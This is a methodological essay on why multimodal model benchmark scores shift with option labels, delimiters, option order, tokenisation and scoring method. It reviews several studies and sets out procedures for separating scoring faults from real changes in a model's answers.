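| Model | Highest | Lowest | Range | Range with coverage of 99% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 78.7% | 77.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.2% | 85.1% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.1% | 69.9% | 11.2 | 4.2 |
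| Phi-4 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.8% | 35.8% | 51.1 | 3.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1% | 8.3% | 70.8 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 91.1% | 3.8% | 87.3 | 31.2 |

Gemma-3's and Qwen2.5-VL's scores barely vary on this dataset, but they vary more on others. Gemma-3's range grows to 6.6 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where it scores lowest with lowercase labels in double brackets, and Qwen2.5-VL's grows to 9.1 points on V\*Bench. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that is stable on one benchmark will be stable on another.

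Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to format either. On V\*Bench, the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL varied by only 2.7 points, but the 27B version of Gemma-3 varied by 5.9, more than the 3.9 of its 4B version. The 7B Qwen model beat the 32B one in 7 of the 48 formats. Two small proprietary models, GPT-5.2-mini and GPT-5.2-nano, each varied by 4.2 points. V\*Bench has only about 190 questions before rotation, so one question changes a score by about half a point.

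### Average effects and what they hide

To estimate the effect of each feature across all models and datasets, Rosenthal and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model:

accuracy = baseline + label effect + delimiter effect + separator effect + group effect + error

The group effect gives each pairing of a model with a dataset its own starting level, so that an easy dataset can't pass for a good format. Compared with lowercase labels, a closing bracket and commas, the estimates are:

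| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uppercase labels | +6 points |
| Numbers as labels | +5 points |
| Double brackets | −6 points |
| Line breaks between options | +1 point |

This equation adds the effects and has no term for combinations, so it spreads the collapse under lowercase labels in double brackets over the separate estimates for case and brackets. The estimated 6-point loss from double brackets is a poor guide to how much any one model loses. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL lose almost nothing, while LLaVA-1.5 can lose 60 points.

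The estimate for numbers should also be treated with caution, because it changed sign when *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* was revised. The figures here come from the revised version. In the first version, numbers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and two of the seven models, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, never produced a valid label when the labels were numbers. In the revision they nearly always do, which probably explains why the estimate, and the advice on whether to use numbers, reversed.

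### What remains when coverage is high

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that failures to follow the instruction play only a minor part in the accuracy changes. Most models do have nearly perfect coverage in most formats. Their leading example is a different matter. LLaVA-OneVision climbs from second-last to first on A-OKVQA when the format changes from lowercase labels, double brackets and line breaks to uppercase labels, full stops and commas. In the first format it gave a valid label on only 47.5% of the questions, and 42.4% of its replies were correct:

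42.4 / 47.5 = 89% of valid replies correct

In the second format, the model gave a valid label every time and scored 89.9%. It seems to have chosen options about equally well in both formats, unless the questions on which it gave valid labels in the first were unusually easy. The format changed whether its replies matched a label exactly.

The last column of the table above also supports this. For Phi-4, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, most of the range disappears when low-coverage formats are excluded. Excluding them separates two problems that need different remedies, but it isn't a fair way to score models because it removes each model's own worst formats.

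Changing the option labels can reverse a ranking even when both models give valid labels. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision beats Qwen2.5-VL by 2 to 4 points in all twelve formats with uppercase labels, but loses by 5 to 26 points in all twelve with Roman numerals. Both models give valid Roman numeral labels more than 99% of the time, so LLaVA-OneVision loses because it names the wrong option more often. None of the five datasets uses Roman numerals as standard, so this reversal is unlikely to affect a published leaderboard.

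A smaller reversal on MME-RealWorld-Lite is more worrying. With lowercase labels, full stops and commas, Phi-4 leads Qwen2.5-VL by 47.8% to 44.8%, but when numbers replace the letters, Qwen2.5-VL leads by 47.5% to 45.5%. Coverage is essentially complete in all four runs, and an evaluator could easily have picked either format.

### How a bracket can change an answer

The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, is part of the explanation. Some tokenisers cut "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the input, although the model is instructed to reply with it. Rosenthal and colleagues compared formats that keep the label as a separate token with formats that fuse it to a bracket. Fusing lowered average accuracy by 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OneVision, 18 for Qwen2-VL and 5 for Phi-3.5. Gemma-3's tokeniser never fuses the label to a bracket, which fits the model's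 small range on A-OKVQA.

The researchers also measured the similarity between the numerical representations of the fused and separate tokens that a model receives. It was low in all four models that lost accuracy. It was much higher in Phi-4, whose accuracy rose by 4 points with fused labels. But Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy also rose, by 1 point, although its tokens were no more similar than Qwen2-VL's, so a model can evidently learn to handle dissimilar tokens.

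This matters for widely used benchmarks, since MMMU and MMMU-Pro both write their labels as "(A)". On A-OKVQA with commas between the options, Qwen2-VL scored 65.9% with "(A)" and 83.6% with "A.". Before testing an open model, an evaluator can run its tokeniser on every combination of label and delimiter in seconds. With a proprietary model, low coverage may be the only sign of a problem.

Tokenisation can't explain why letters do better than numbers when both remain separate tokens. Familiarity from training doesn't easily explain it either, because Greek letter names, which rarely label options, did about as well as ordinary letters on V\*Bench and better than numbers or Roman numerals. Rosenthal and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Some heads concentrate on the option labels and help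 to copy one into the reply. Accuracy was higher for label styles where those heads singled out one option more decisively, with a correlation of 0.93 on both datasets tested. Each correlation rests on only four or five label styles, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

### Three attempts to correct the bias

If bias in option selection caused the changes in rank, correcting it under a single format might give the same ranking as averaging over 48 formats. Rosenthal and colleagues tried three existing correction methods.

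Position-invariant accuracy is calculated from ordinary replies. It weights the model's correct answers at each position by how often the model was right when it chose that position, so a model gains less from a position it picks indiscriminately.

PriDe works from the probabilities that a model gives to the labels. It first estimates how much the model favours each label whatever the question, then divides that preference out. Suppose a model gives A an average of 40% and B, C and D 20% each. On one question it gives A 45% and B 35%. Then:

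A: 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13

B: 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75

PriDe chooses B, although the model would have replied A.

The third method, a cloze prompt with length normalisation, uses no option labels. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text after the question, adjusts it for length and selects the option with the highest adjusted probability.

The table shows how many of the seven models each approach ranked the same as the 48-format average did. PriDe and position-invariant accuracy need a fixed number of options, so they don't work on V\*Bench.

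| Approach | A-OKVQA | HRBench-4K | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format, no correction | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Position-invariant accuracy | 2 | 4 | – |
| PriDe | 4 | 5 | – |
| Cloze prompt | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Position-invariant accuracy doesn't help when a reply contains no label, so LLaVA-OneVision stays far down the A-OKVQA ranking. PriDe avoids this problem by comparing the labels' probabilities directly, and LLaVA-1.5 rises from 12% to 77%. But PriDe removes only a constant preference for certain labels, and a fused token or an unfamiliar label style causes other kinds of errors. The cloze prompt changes the task. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL drops to 74.9% on A-OKVQA, while LLaVA-OneVision reaches 96.6%, higher than in any of the 48 formats.

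The 48-format average is a debatable target. LLaVA-OneVision ranks first on A-OKVQA under PriDe with 91.4%, close to its score with uppercase labels. It ranks third on the 48-format average, which includes Roman numerals and the formats in which the model gave hardly any valid labels. PriDe's estimate may be more useful to someone who wants to know what a model can do when the format suits it.

Removing the options gives another ranking. Rosenthal and colleagues had the models answer in their own words and used a language model to judge the replies. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. The judge came from the same family as some of the models it judged, so its errors may have favoured them.

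### Six orders of the same evidence

Rotation averages out the effect of option order. Paruchuri and colleagues instead measure order sensitivity directly in an audit called Facet-Probe. It covers 18 models available in May 2026, six of them proprietary, with 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials. The audit reorders five kinds of input: answer options, evidence passages, ranked documents, sets of images, and sequences that mix text with images.

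Each model answers each item under six orders. The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes at least once:

flip rate = (items with more than one distinct answer over the six orders) / (all items)

When the options move, the evaluator has to translate each letter back into the option it stood for, because a model that always picks the newspaper will give different letters. Here are four invented items after that step:

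| Item | Answers under six orders | Times correct | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newspaper six times (correct) | 6 | No |
| 2 | Red five times (correct), blue once | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Bus six times (wrong) | 0 | No |
| 4 | Three three times (correct), four three times | 3 | Yes |

The flip rate is 2/4, or 50%, and average accuracy is 14/24, or 58%. Item 3 counts as stable although the model is always wrong, so the flip rate should be reported alongside accuracy. The flip rate also counts items 2 and 4 equally, although the model's answers to one are far less stable than its answers to the other.

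The flip rate also rises with the number of orders tested. Suppose that, on every item, a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one particular alternative 5% of the time. Its expected flip rate is about 10% with two orders, 14% with three and 26% with six. A model that seldom departs from its usual answer can therefore have a flip rate of 26%, and rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of orders.

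These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
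| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Kimi-VL | 45 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 59 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| Mean of all 18 | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

No model gave stable answers under every kind of reordering. Mean flip rates for the five kinds range from 24% to 50%, and even the steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averages 13.4%. More capable models flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.95, though the researchers estimated capability from the same replies that produced the flip rates. Stability also depends on which input is reordered. ChatGPT 5.5 is steadier than Claude Opus 4.7 when the answer options are reordered, but much less steady when the documents are reordered.

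The table is seriously limited for multimodal evaluation because its figures for options, passages and documents all come from text-only datasets. Only the images and mixed columns test anything visual. The images column relies mainly on 195 medical questions, because most items in the other image dataset referred to an image's position. In the mixed column, a language model judges whether longer answers agree, which probably inflates the flip rates. On a subset with short correct answers, this judge produced flip rates for the Gemini models that were 5 to 11 points higher than those from direct comparison with the correct answers.

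On MathVision, a set of mathematics questions with figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 29% of items and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%, compared with 11% and 17% in the options column. Moving the options may therefore have a larger effect in visual questions than in text questions, though the MathVision questions may just be harder.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Some answers change even when nothing in the prompt does. A provider's servers can introduce small variations, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable token. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore sent the same order six times and measured the flip rate again. This is the noise floor, and subtracting it estimates how much of the instability comes from order:

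effect of order = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six identical prompts

| Dataset and model | Six orders | Six identical prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA (medical images), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA (medical images), Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA (text passages), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA (text passages), Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

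Flash changes its answer on one medical question in seven when the images are reordered, but most of that flip rate also appears in the control, where the order stays the same. The remaining 4 percentage points could be chance, since their standard error is about 3 points if both rates come from the 195 screened items and vary independently. The 7-point difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less likely to be chance.

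The subtraction gives an estimate for a set of items but can't identify which flips were caused by order. The estimate can also be negative. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the noise floor on both datasets rises close to the flip rate for reordered prompts, so the flip rate is no longer informative about order.

Paruchuri and colleagues report this control at temperature 0 for only eight combinations of model, dataset and kind of reordering, all with Gemini models. Those models needed it less than the reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't accept a temperature setting. In a separate check with three identical calls, ChatGPT 5.5 gave differing answers 29% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 6%. The 2-point gap between the average flip rates of those two models, 19% and 17%, is therefore very weak evidence of which is more sensitive to order.

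### Remedies that Facet-Probe tested

Asking a question in several orders and taking a majority vote raises accuracy slightly. Over 26 combinations, also with Gemini models, average accuracy was 62.9% with one order, 64.8% with a vote over three and 64.0% with a vote over six. Asking twice and discarding items on which the answers disagreed also gave 64.8%, on the 80% of items that remained. Discarding items may suit a deployed system that can pass hard cases to a person, but in a benchmark it mostly removes hard questions.

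A larger budget for hidden reasoning lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA from 41% to 28%, but made no difference on an easier text dataset, where the rate was already near 11%. A short notice about order slightly raised the average flip rate across five models. All seven models tested flipped more often than their stated confidence implied, by 9 to 62 points.

The most promising prompt change has the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before it answers. On MedXpertQA, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 26% to 30%. On MathVision, neither model's rate changed. Adding a step that reconciled several passes made both models worse on MedXpertQA than the rewrite alone did.

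Paruchuri and colleagues take this as a sign that prompt remedies don't carry over from text to visual reasoning, though they say they haven't proved it. One possible reason is that a model can put written passages into a standard form but can't do the same to a figure it has misread. There may be a simpler explanation, because the test reordered passages on MedXpertQA but answer options on MathVision. Rewriting the evidence might help with reordered passages but not with reordered options, whether or not the question has a picture. It also did nothing useful for reordered options in two text datasets, although flip rates there were only 6% and 10% to begin with. A proper test of the visual explanation would reorder the same kind of input in both forms, such as passages presented as text and then as photographs of the same pages.

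## Checking whether the scoring method caused the difference

When a score falls after a change of prompt, the model may have chosen worse answers, or the evaluator's software may have stopped recognising correct ones. A table of accuracies doesn't show which happened. Evaluators mark replies in four main ways, and a change of prompt can cause any of them to mark a correct answer as wrong.

### Comparing the probabilities of option labels

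In this method, the evaluator looks up the probability of each option label as the first token and counts the most probable label as the answer, without having the model write a reply. This takes little compute, but it requires access to the probabilities, which usually means an open model. Because the method yields an answer for every item, coverage is always 100% and can't be used to detect problems.

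Suppose a model receives the bus-stop item under p1 and gives B, the newspaper, a probability of 90%. The evaluator then asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option" plus the letter. The model now gives "I" 98%, A 0.6% and B 0.4%, so the scorer records A, the umbrella. If the model had continued, it would have written that it chose B. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this misalignment. It also describes misinterpretation, where the first token looks like a label but has another function. For example, if a reply begins "A newspaper", the scorer treats the article "A" as the label for the umbrella.

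The scoring method can change how models rank. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b trailed Llama2-13b by 10 points on MMLU, a set of text-only exam questions, when scoring used the first token of each response, but led by 3 points when it used the written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two methods disagreed on more than 60% of answers in the worst cases, and that stricter instructions about the first token didn't fix the problem.

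Researchers still use probabilities to score multimodal models. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used them to score four sizes of Qwen3-VL on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 62% to 66%, but the 32-billion-parameter version scored only 44%. Wani and colleagues link the drop to the scoring method and don't rely on that model for their conclusions about size.

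### Matching a fixed pattern

Here the model writes a reply and a program searches it for an answer. Nearly any pattern will work if the model replies "B" to p1, but a new prompt may lead it to write a sentence such as "The answer is a newspaper". One of the patterns in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) takes the letter after "the answer is" and ignores case, so it would match the "a" in "a newspaper" and return option A. That study reduces such errors by also sending each reply to GPT-4o mini and preferring its result.

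Fallback rules also cause errors. *ABCD* (2026) describes the one used for MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with ten options, which takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. A reply that ends "as far as I can tell" is therefore scored as option I. For most models in *ABCD*, over 95% of replies matched the main pattern, but for two DeepSeek models only 70% to 80% did, so the fallback rules affect some models much more than others.

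Some researchers avoid pattern matching because replies vary so much. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask yes-or-no questions about images and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, ignoring case. They use one prompt throughout, so changes in wording can't affect the scoring. When evaluators do use pattern matching, a score far below chance is a good reason to read the raw replies. Smaller errors are harder to notice but can still distort a ranking. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested text models, pattern matching moved Qwen-3 32B down 18 places on multiple-choice tasks and Gemma-3 4B up six.

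### Extracting the answer with another model

A second language model can extract answers from untidy replies, but how it handles an incomplete reply depends on its instructions. Suppose a prompt asks for reasoning and the reply is cut off at the length limit after "It isn't an umbrella, and he has no luggage", which leaves only the newspaper, option B. Ismithdeen and colleagues ask their extractor to infer the most likely intended answer, so it could return B. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read text inside images, tells its extractor not to infer missing answers and counts a reply with no identifiable final answer as wrong.

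The strict instruction misses some right answers, and the lenient one may supply answers the model never reached. The two would almost always agree under p1, which asks for a letter. The choice of extractor therefore matters more when a prompt produces longer replies.

### Judging a free answer against a reference

Some benchmarks have no answer options and store only a reference answer. Many of these compare the reply with the reference as a string of characters. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the airline in a photo as "Air France" and gets no credit because the reference is "Airfrance".

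Ye and colleagues used a language model as a judge to recheck more than 37,000 replies that official scoring had marked wrong, from six multimodal models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of each model's rechecked replies, enough to raise scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On the machine-written part of ChartQA, where most answers are numbers or similarly fixed, it accepted at most 4%. The ranking of the four open models changed little, with one pair of adjacent models swapping places on each of two benchmarks. Because the judge rechecked only replies marked wrong, the audit could only raise scores.

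Harmless rewording of the prompt also flipped 6% to 23% of item outcomes under official scoring. Those flips include both answers that really changed and answers that the model only spelled or phrased differently.

A model judge handles phrasing better but still makes mistakes. In *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge agreed with hand labels on 497 of 500 free-form answers and wrongly rejected the other three because of an extra qualifier. A new prompt that changes a model's reply from "newspaper" to "a folded evening newspaper" creates more chances for that error.

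The judge's own prompt can also affect the result. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's prompt changed its verdicts more than repeating the same prompt did, especially when the judge gave ratings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on only 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. That sample is tiny, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking one against a reference. Still, an evaluator should keep the judge and its prompt fixed throughout a comparison.

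### How much sensitivity a better scorer removes

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model on up to six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. None of the tasks used images.

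On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5.)

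They measured how closely the rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
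| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice, and there "rigid scoring" means comparing label probabilities, whereas the judge read written replies. Changing the scorer therefore also changed what was scored. Several templates ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option" before the letter, and first-token scoring fails with those templates. So the very large gains on these benchmarks are strong evidence against using label probabilities with varied templates, but weaker evidence about pattern matching on written replies, which is more common in multimodal work.

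The rules for MATH simplify mathematical expressions and check whether two of them are equivalent. They gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a well-designed program can evidently do the scoring without a model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the four models still changed places often even with the judge, where the correlation was 0.50.

Hua and colleagues also had three people mark replies to 50 questions per benchmark, using one model for each benchmark. Over all six benchmarks, the marks agreed well with the judge's. On 73% of the questions, the reply was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates have minimal impact. Correctness changed at least once on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. These changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score, but they can't come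 from rigid scoring, because people did the marking.

Multimodal results are also mixed. In the 48-format study, low coverage explained much of the variation in several models' scores, but one reversal in the ranking of two models remained even when nearly every reply had a valid label.

### What the 74.7-point span measures

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, seem to find the opposite. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three text-only benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. One language model reworded each problem, a second discarded any version whose answer had changed, and a third judged the replies. About 20 rewordings per problem survived. The headline result is an average span of 74.7 percentage points between worst-case and best-case accuracy, defined as follows:

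worst case = share of problems answered correctly in the original and in every rewording

best case = share of problems answered correctly in at least one version

Phi-4's ordinary score on GSM8K was 93.4%, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. The worst case counts a problem as wrong if the model failed it under any wording, and the best case counts it as right if the model solved it under any wording. No single wording of the whole benchmark produced either extreme.

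An invented model shows how far this can be from a spread of scores. It sees 21 versions of each problem and has an independent 90% chance of being right on each. It would score about 90% on any version of the whole benchmark, but:

worst case = 0.9²¹ = 11%

best case = 1 − 0.1²¹ ≈ 100%

The span is 89 points, even though every version has the same expected score. The 74.7 points therefore can't be compared with a spread between whole-benchmark scores, such as the 1 to 5 points expected from plain rewording. The figure is closer to a flip rate, which also grows with the number of versions. One rewording per problem exposed only 30% of the unstable problems, while ten exposed 93%.

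The most comparable figure in *Flaw or Artifact?* is 27%, the share of questions on which human markers saw correctness change. This is still much lower than 74.7%, but Thakur and colleagues used more versions and rewrote the problems themselves, for example by adding a persona or turning a problem into a series of questions. Hua and colleagues mostly changed the template around a fixed question. The two studies differ less than their headline results suggest, because a model's answers can be unstable on many items while its total score hardly changes.

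Thakur and colleagues put different models in the three roles and found average spans of about 60 to 62 points. The ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed. A quirk of one judge therefore can't explain most of the span, but a weakness common to all the judges or validators might. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the judges or the validators against human judgement. They also collected only one answer per phrasing, so the study has no noise floor.

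The study's opening example shows why a human check matters. The original problem gives the thicknesses of some books, and the task is to find the total. The reworded version, printed with some text omitted, contains only questions and none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, and the study counts this as a failure. If the omitted text didn't contain the measurements either, Phi-4 was right. This type of rewording made 48.9% of correct answers incorrect, more than any other type, while added whitespace made 11.7% incorrect.

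### What a 99% extraction check rules out

Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their scorer by hand. On MMStar, in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o, the extracted letter matched the one a person would reasonably infer. An error rate of 0.7% would affect only about 10 of the 1,500 items, so misreading is unlikely to have caused GPT-4o's gain of nearly nine points when it was allowed to reason.

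That reasoning assumes that the errors were spread evenly over the prompts. Ismithdeen and colleagues report an error rate for each model but not for each prompt. If they sampled all 59 prompts equally, a 0.7% error rate could also mean that 41% of the replies to one prompt were misread and there were no errors on the others. Error rates for each prompt would show how the errors were distributed.

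The check also provides little information about the other eight models, which gave strange replies more often. On MVBench, for instance, InternVL2.5-1B answered one prompt with "$ERROR" and another with "Incorrect". A person couldn't infer a letter from those replies either, so the extractor would be right to return nothing, and even a perfect extractor can have poor coverage. A match between extracted and inferred letters also wouldn't reveal that a prompt had caused more refusals. GPT-4o refused more often when the prompt contained a dollar sign before the word "LETTER", and Ismithdeen and colleagues removed the sign from its prompts.

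### Stable answers and stable processing

Even if the scorer is sound and the answers don't change, the model may not have processed both inputs in the same way. Wani and colleagues tested this by altering images rather than prompts. They shifted, cropped, scaled and rotated the images or laid text over them, and recorded both the model's answer and its internal representation of the input.

Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench. At least one alteration changed the answer on 37.6% of images. Wani and colleagues measured internal change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Just before the model answered an open question, the average similarity to the original was 0.99 after a shift and 0.87 after a text overlay. About four in five answers did not change after an overlay, so many probably stayed the same despite a considerable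 internal change.

A stable answer therefore doesn't show stable processing. The practical importance is less clear, because the overlays contained messages such as "Answer is X", and a model should represent an image differently when it contains a written hint. Shifting the image caused only small internal changes but still changed about 6% of answers.

For an evaluator with access to probabilities, the margin is easier to use:

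margin = log(probability of chosen option) − log(probability of runner-up)

A model that assigns 90% to the newspaper and 5% to the runner-up has a margin of 2.9. If it assigns 48% and 44%, the margin is only 0.09 and the next small change could switch its answer, but a list of answers shows the newspaper in both cases.

### Separating scoring faults from wrong answers

The following procedure separates the two causes. Apart from the reading, it costs little once the evaluator has the replies.

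1. Save every raw reply with its item, prompt and model version, and the reason the reply ended. Record refusals separately from replies that the software couldn't read.
2. Compute coverage for each model under each prompt, before any rule fills the gaps. *ABCD*, for example, substitutes a random answer when it finds none, which can hide a loss of coverage.
3. Re-mark the same replies with a second scorer that is likely to make different mistakes, such as a model extractor after an exact match. Re-mark the baseline replies too. Running the model again would add new variation.
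4. Read a sample of the items whose marks changed between prompts, and of those on which the scorers disagree. Hide the prompt from the reader where possible.
5. Attribute to the model only the change that remains, and compare it with the noise floor.

A model's score on a 200-item benchmark might fall by 12 points when the prompt changes from p1 to p3. The first scorer accepts only an exact label.

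| | p1 | p3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a valid label | 200 (100%) | 178 (89%) |
| Correct, first scorer | 160 (80%) | 136 (68%) |
| Correct, second scorer | 160 (80%) | 154 (77%) |

Under p3, 22 replies have no valid label. The second scorer finds that 18 of them name the right option in words and 4 name a wrong one. The fall then divides as follows:

scoring = (77 − 68) − (80 − 80) = 9 points

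model = 80 − 77 = 3 points

The second bracket is zero here because both scorers agree on p1. If the second scorer had also raised the p1 score, omitting that bracket would have overstated how much of the fall was due to scoring. Coverage alone gives only a rough estimate of the scoring effect, since coverage fell by 11 points and scoring accounted for a 9-point fall.

Reading the replies can still overturn this division, because the extractor might have supplied some of the 18 recovered answers itself. Reading can also show that the scorer was largely not at fault. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), only 2 of 160 replies contained a valid answer that the extractor had missed, so the models were responsible for nearly all of the lost marks.

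The remaining 3 points may not be a real effect of the prompt. Suppose that, under the second scorer, 14 items went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The net loss is 6 items, or 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance could easily account for it.

Whether the other 9 points should count against the model depends on the purpose of the test. They shouldn't if the test is meant to measure what the model can recognize in an image, because it identified the newspaper. If other software will read the model's replies and needs a bare letter, all 22 unreadable replies are failures, including the 18 that were right.

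## Why there is no common prompting protocol

Prompts are normally paired with scorers. An exact-match scorer needs a prompt that asks for only the option letter, while a model extractor can handle responses to a prompt that just asks for the right answer. Benchmarks and evaluation toolkits each use their own pairing, and Rosenthal and colleagues found no standard format in the literature.

### Five benchmarks, four layouts

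Rosenthal and colleagues list these defaults for the five benchmarks in their study:

| Benchmark | Options per item | Labels | Delimiter | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 4 | Lowercase | Double brackets | Line break |
| HRBench-4K | 4 | Uppercase | Full stop | Line break |
| MMBench | 2 to 4 | Uppercase | Full stop | Semicolon |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 5 | Uppercase | Double brackets | Line break |
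| V\*Bench | 2 to 4 | Uppercase | Full stop | Line break |

Of the five benchmarks, only HRBench-4K and V\*Bench share a default prompt layout, though the tasks don't seem to require different punctuation. Running all five with their defaults therefore gives the model four layouts, and averaging the scores combines results from all four. A model that handles lowercase labels in double brackets poorly will lose points only on A-OKVQA, and a reader could easily mistake this for weak general knowledge.

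The instructions differ too. Rosenthal and colleagues quote the V\*Bench instruction as "Please select the correct answer from the options above." This doesn't specify whether the model should reply with the option's label or its text, and they warn that such vagueness can lower coverage. They wrote a stricter instruction for their own runs, so the scores they report for a benchmark's standard layout don't come from its full original prompt.

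### What the toolkits do by default

Many evaluators never write a prompt. They use a toolkit, which is software that loads a benchmark, builds the prompts, runs the model and marks the replies. VLMEvalKit is one of the main toolkits for multimodal models. By default, it lays out the options and instruction of a multiple-choice item like this:

```
A. An umbrella
B. A newspaper
C. A suitcase
D. A guitar case
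Please select the correct answer from the options above.
```

The last line is word for word the instruction that Rosenthal and colleagues attribute to V\*Bench, so a prompt attributed to a benchmark may come from a toolkit. This layout also uses line breaks, whereas they list semicolons for MMBench. An evaluator who ran MMBench with this layout and one who followed their table could both believe they had used the standard format.

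A second toolkit, EvalScope, takes a very different approach to CMMU, a benchmark of Chinese school subjects. The template in EvalScope's *VLM Benchmarks* is in Chinese. Translated loosely and filled in with the bus-stop item, it becomes:

```
Answer this single-choice question by picking the correct option.
Finish with a line in the form "Answer: [LETTER]", using A, B, C or D.
Work through the problem step by step first.
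```

Question: What is the man at the bus stop holding?
Options:
[the four options]
```

Unlike VLMEvalKit's default, this template asks for reasoning and fixes the form of the reply. In the 61-prompt study, replacing a request for only a letter with an instruction to put the answer on the last line added nearly 13 points to GPT-4o's score on MMMU-Pro, so the difference between these two templates could easily matter more than the difference between two models.

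VLMEvalKit also lets the code for a particular model override the benchmark's prompt. When a user runs a model on a benchmark, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The toolkit checks whether the model has its own prompt-building function and whether that function applies to this benchmark.
2. If it does, the model's function writes the prompt.
3. Otherwise, the benchmark's function writes it.

Qwen2-VL and InternVL have their own extensive prompt-building code. A user who compares Qwen2-VL with a model that lacks such code may therefore send the two models different text, even with the same command and benchmark name. The user can edit the function that decides where this code overrides the default prompt, but only if they know the function exists.

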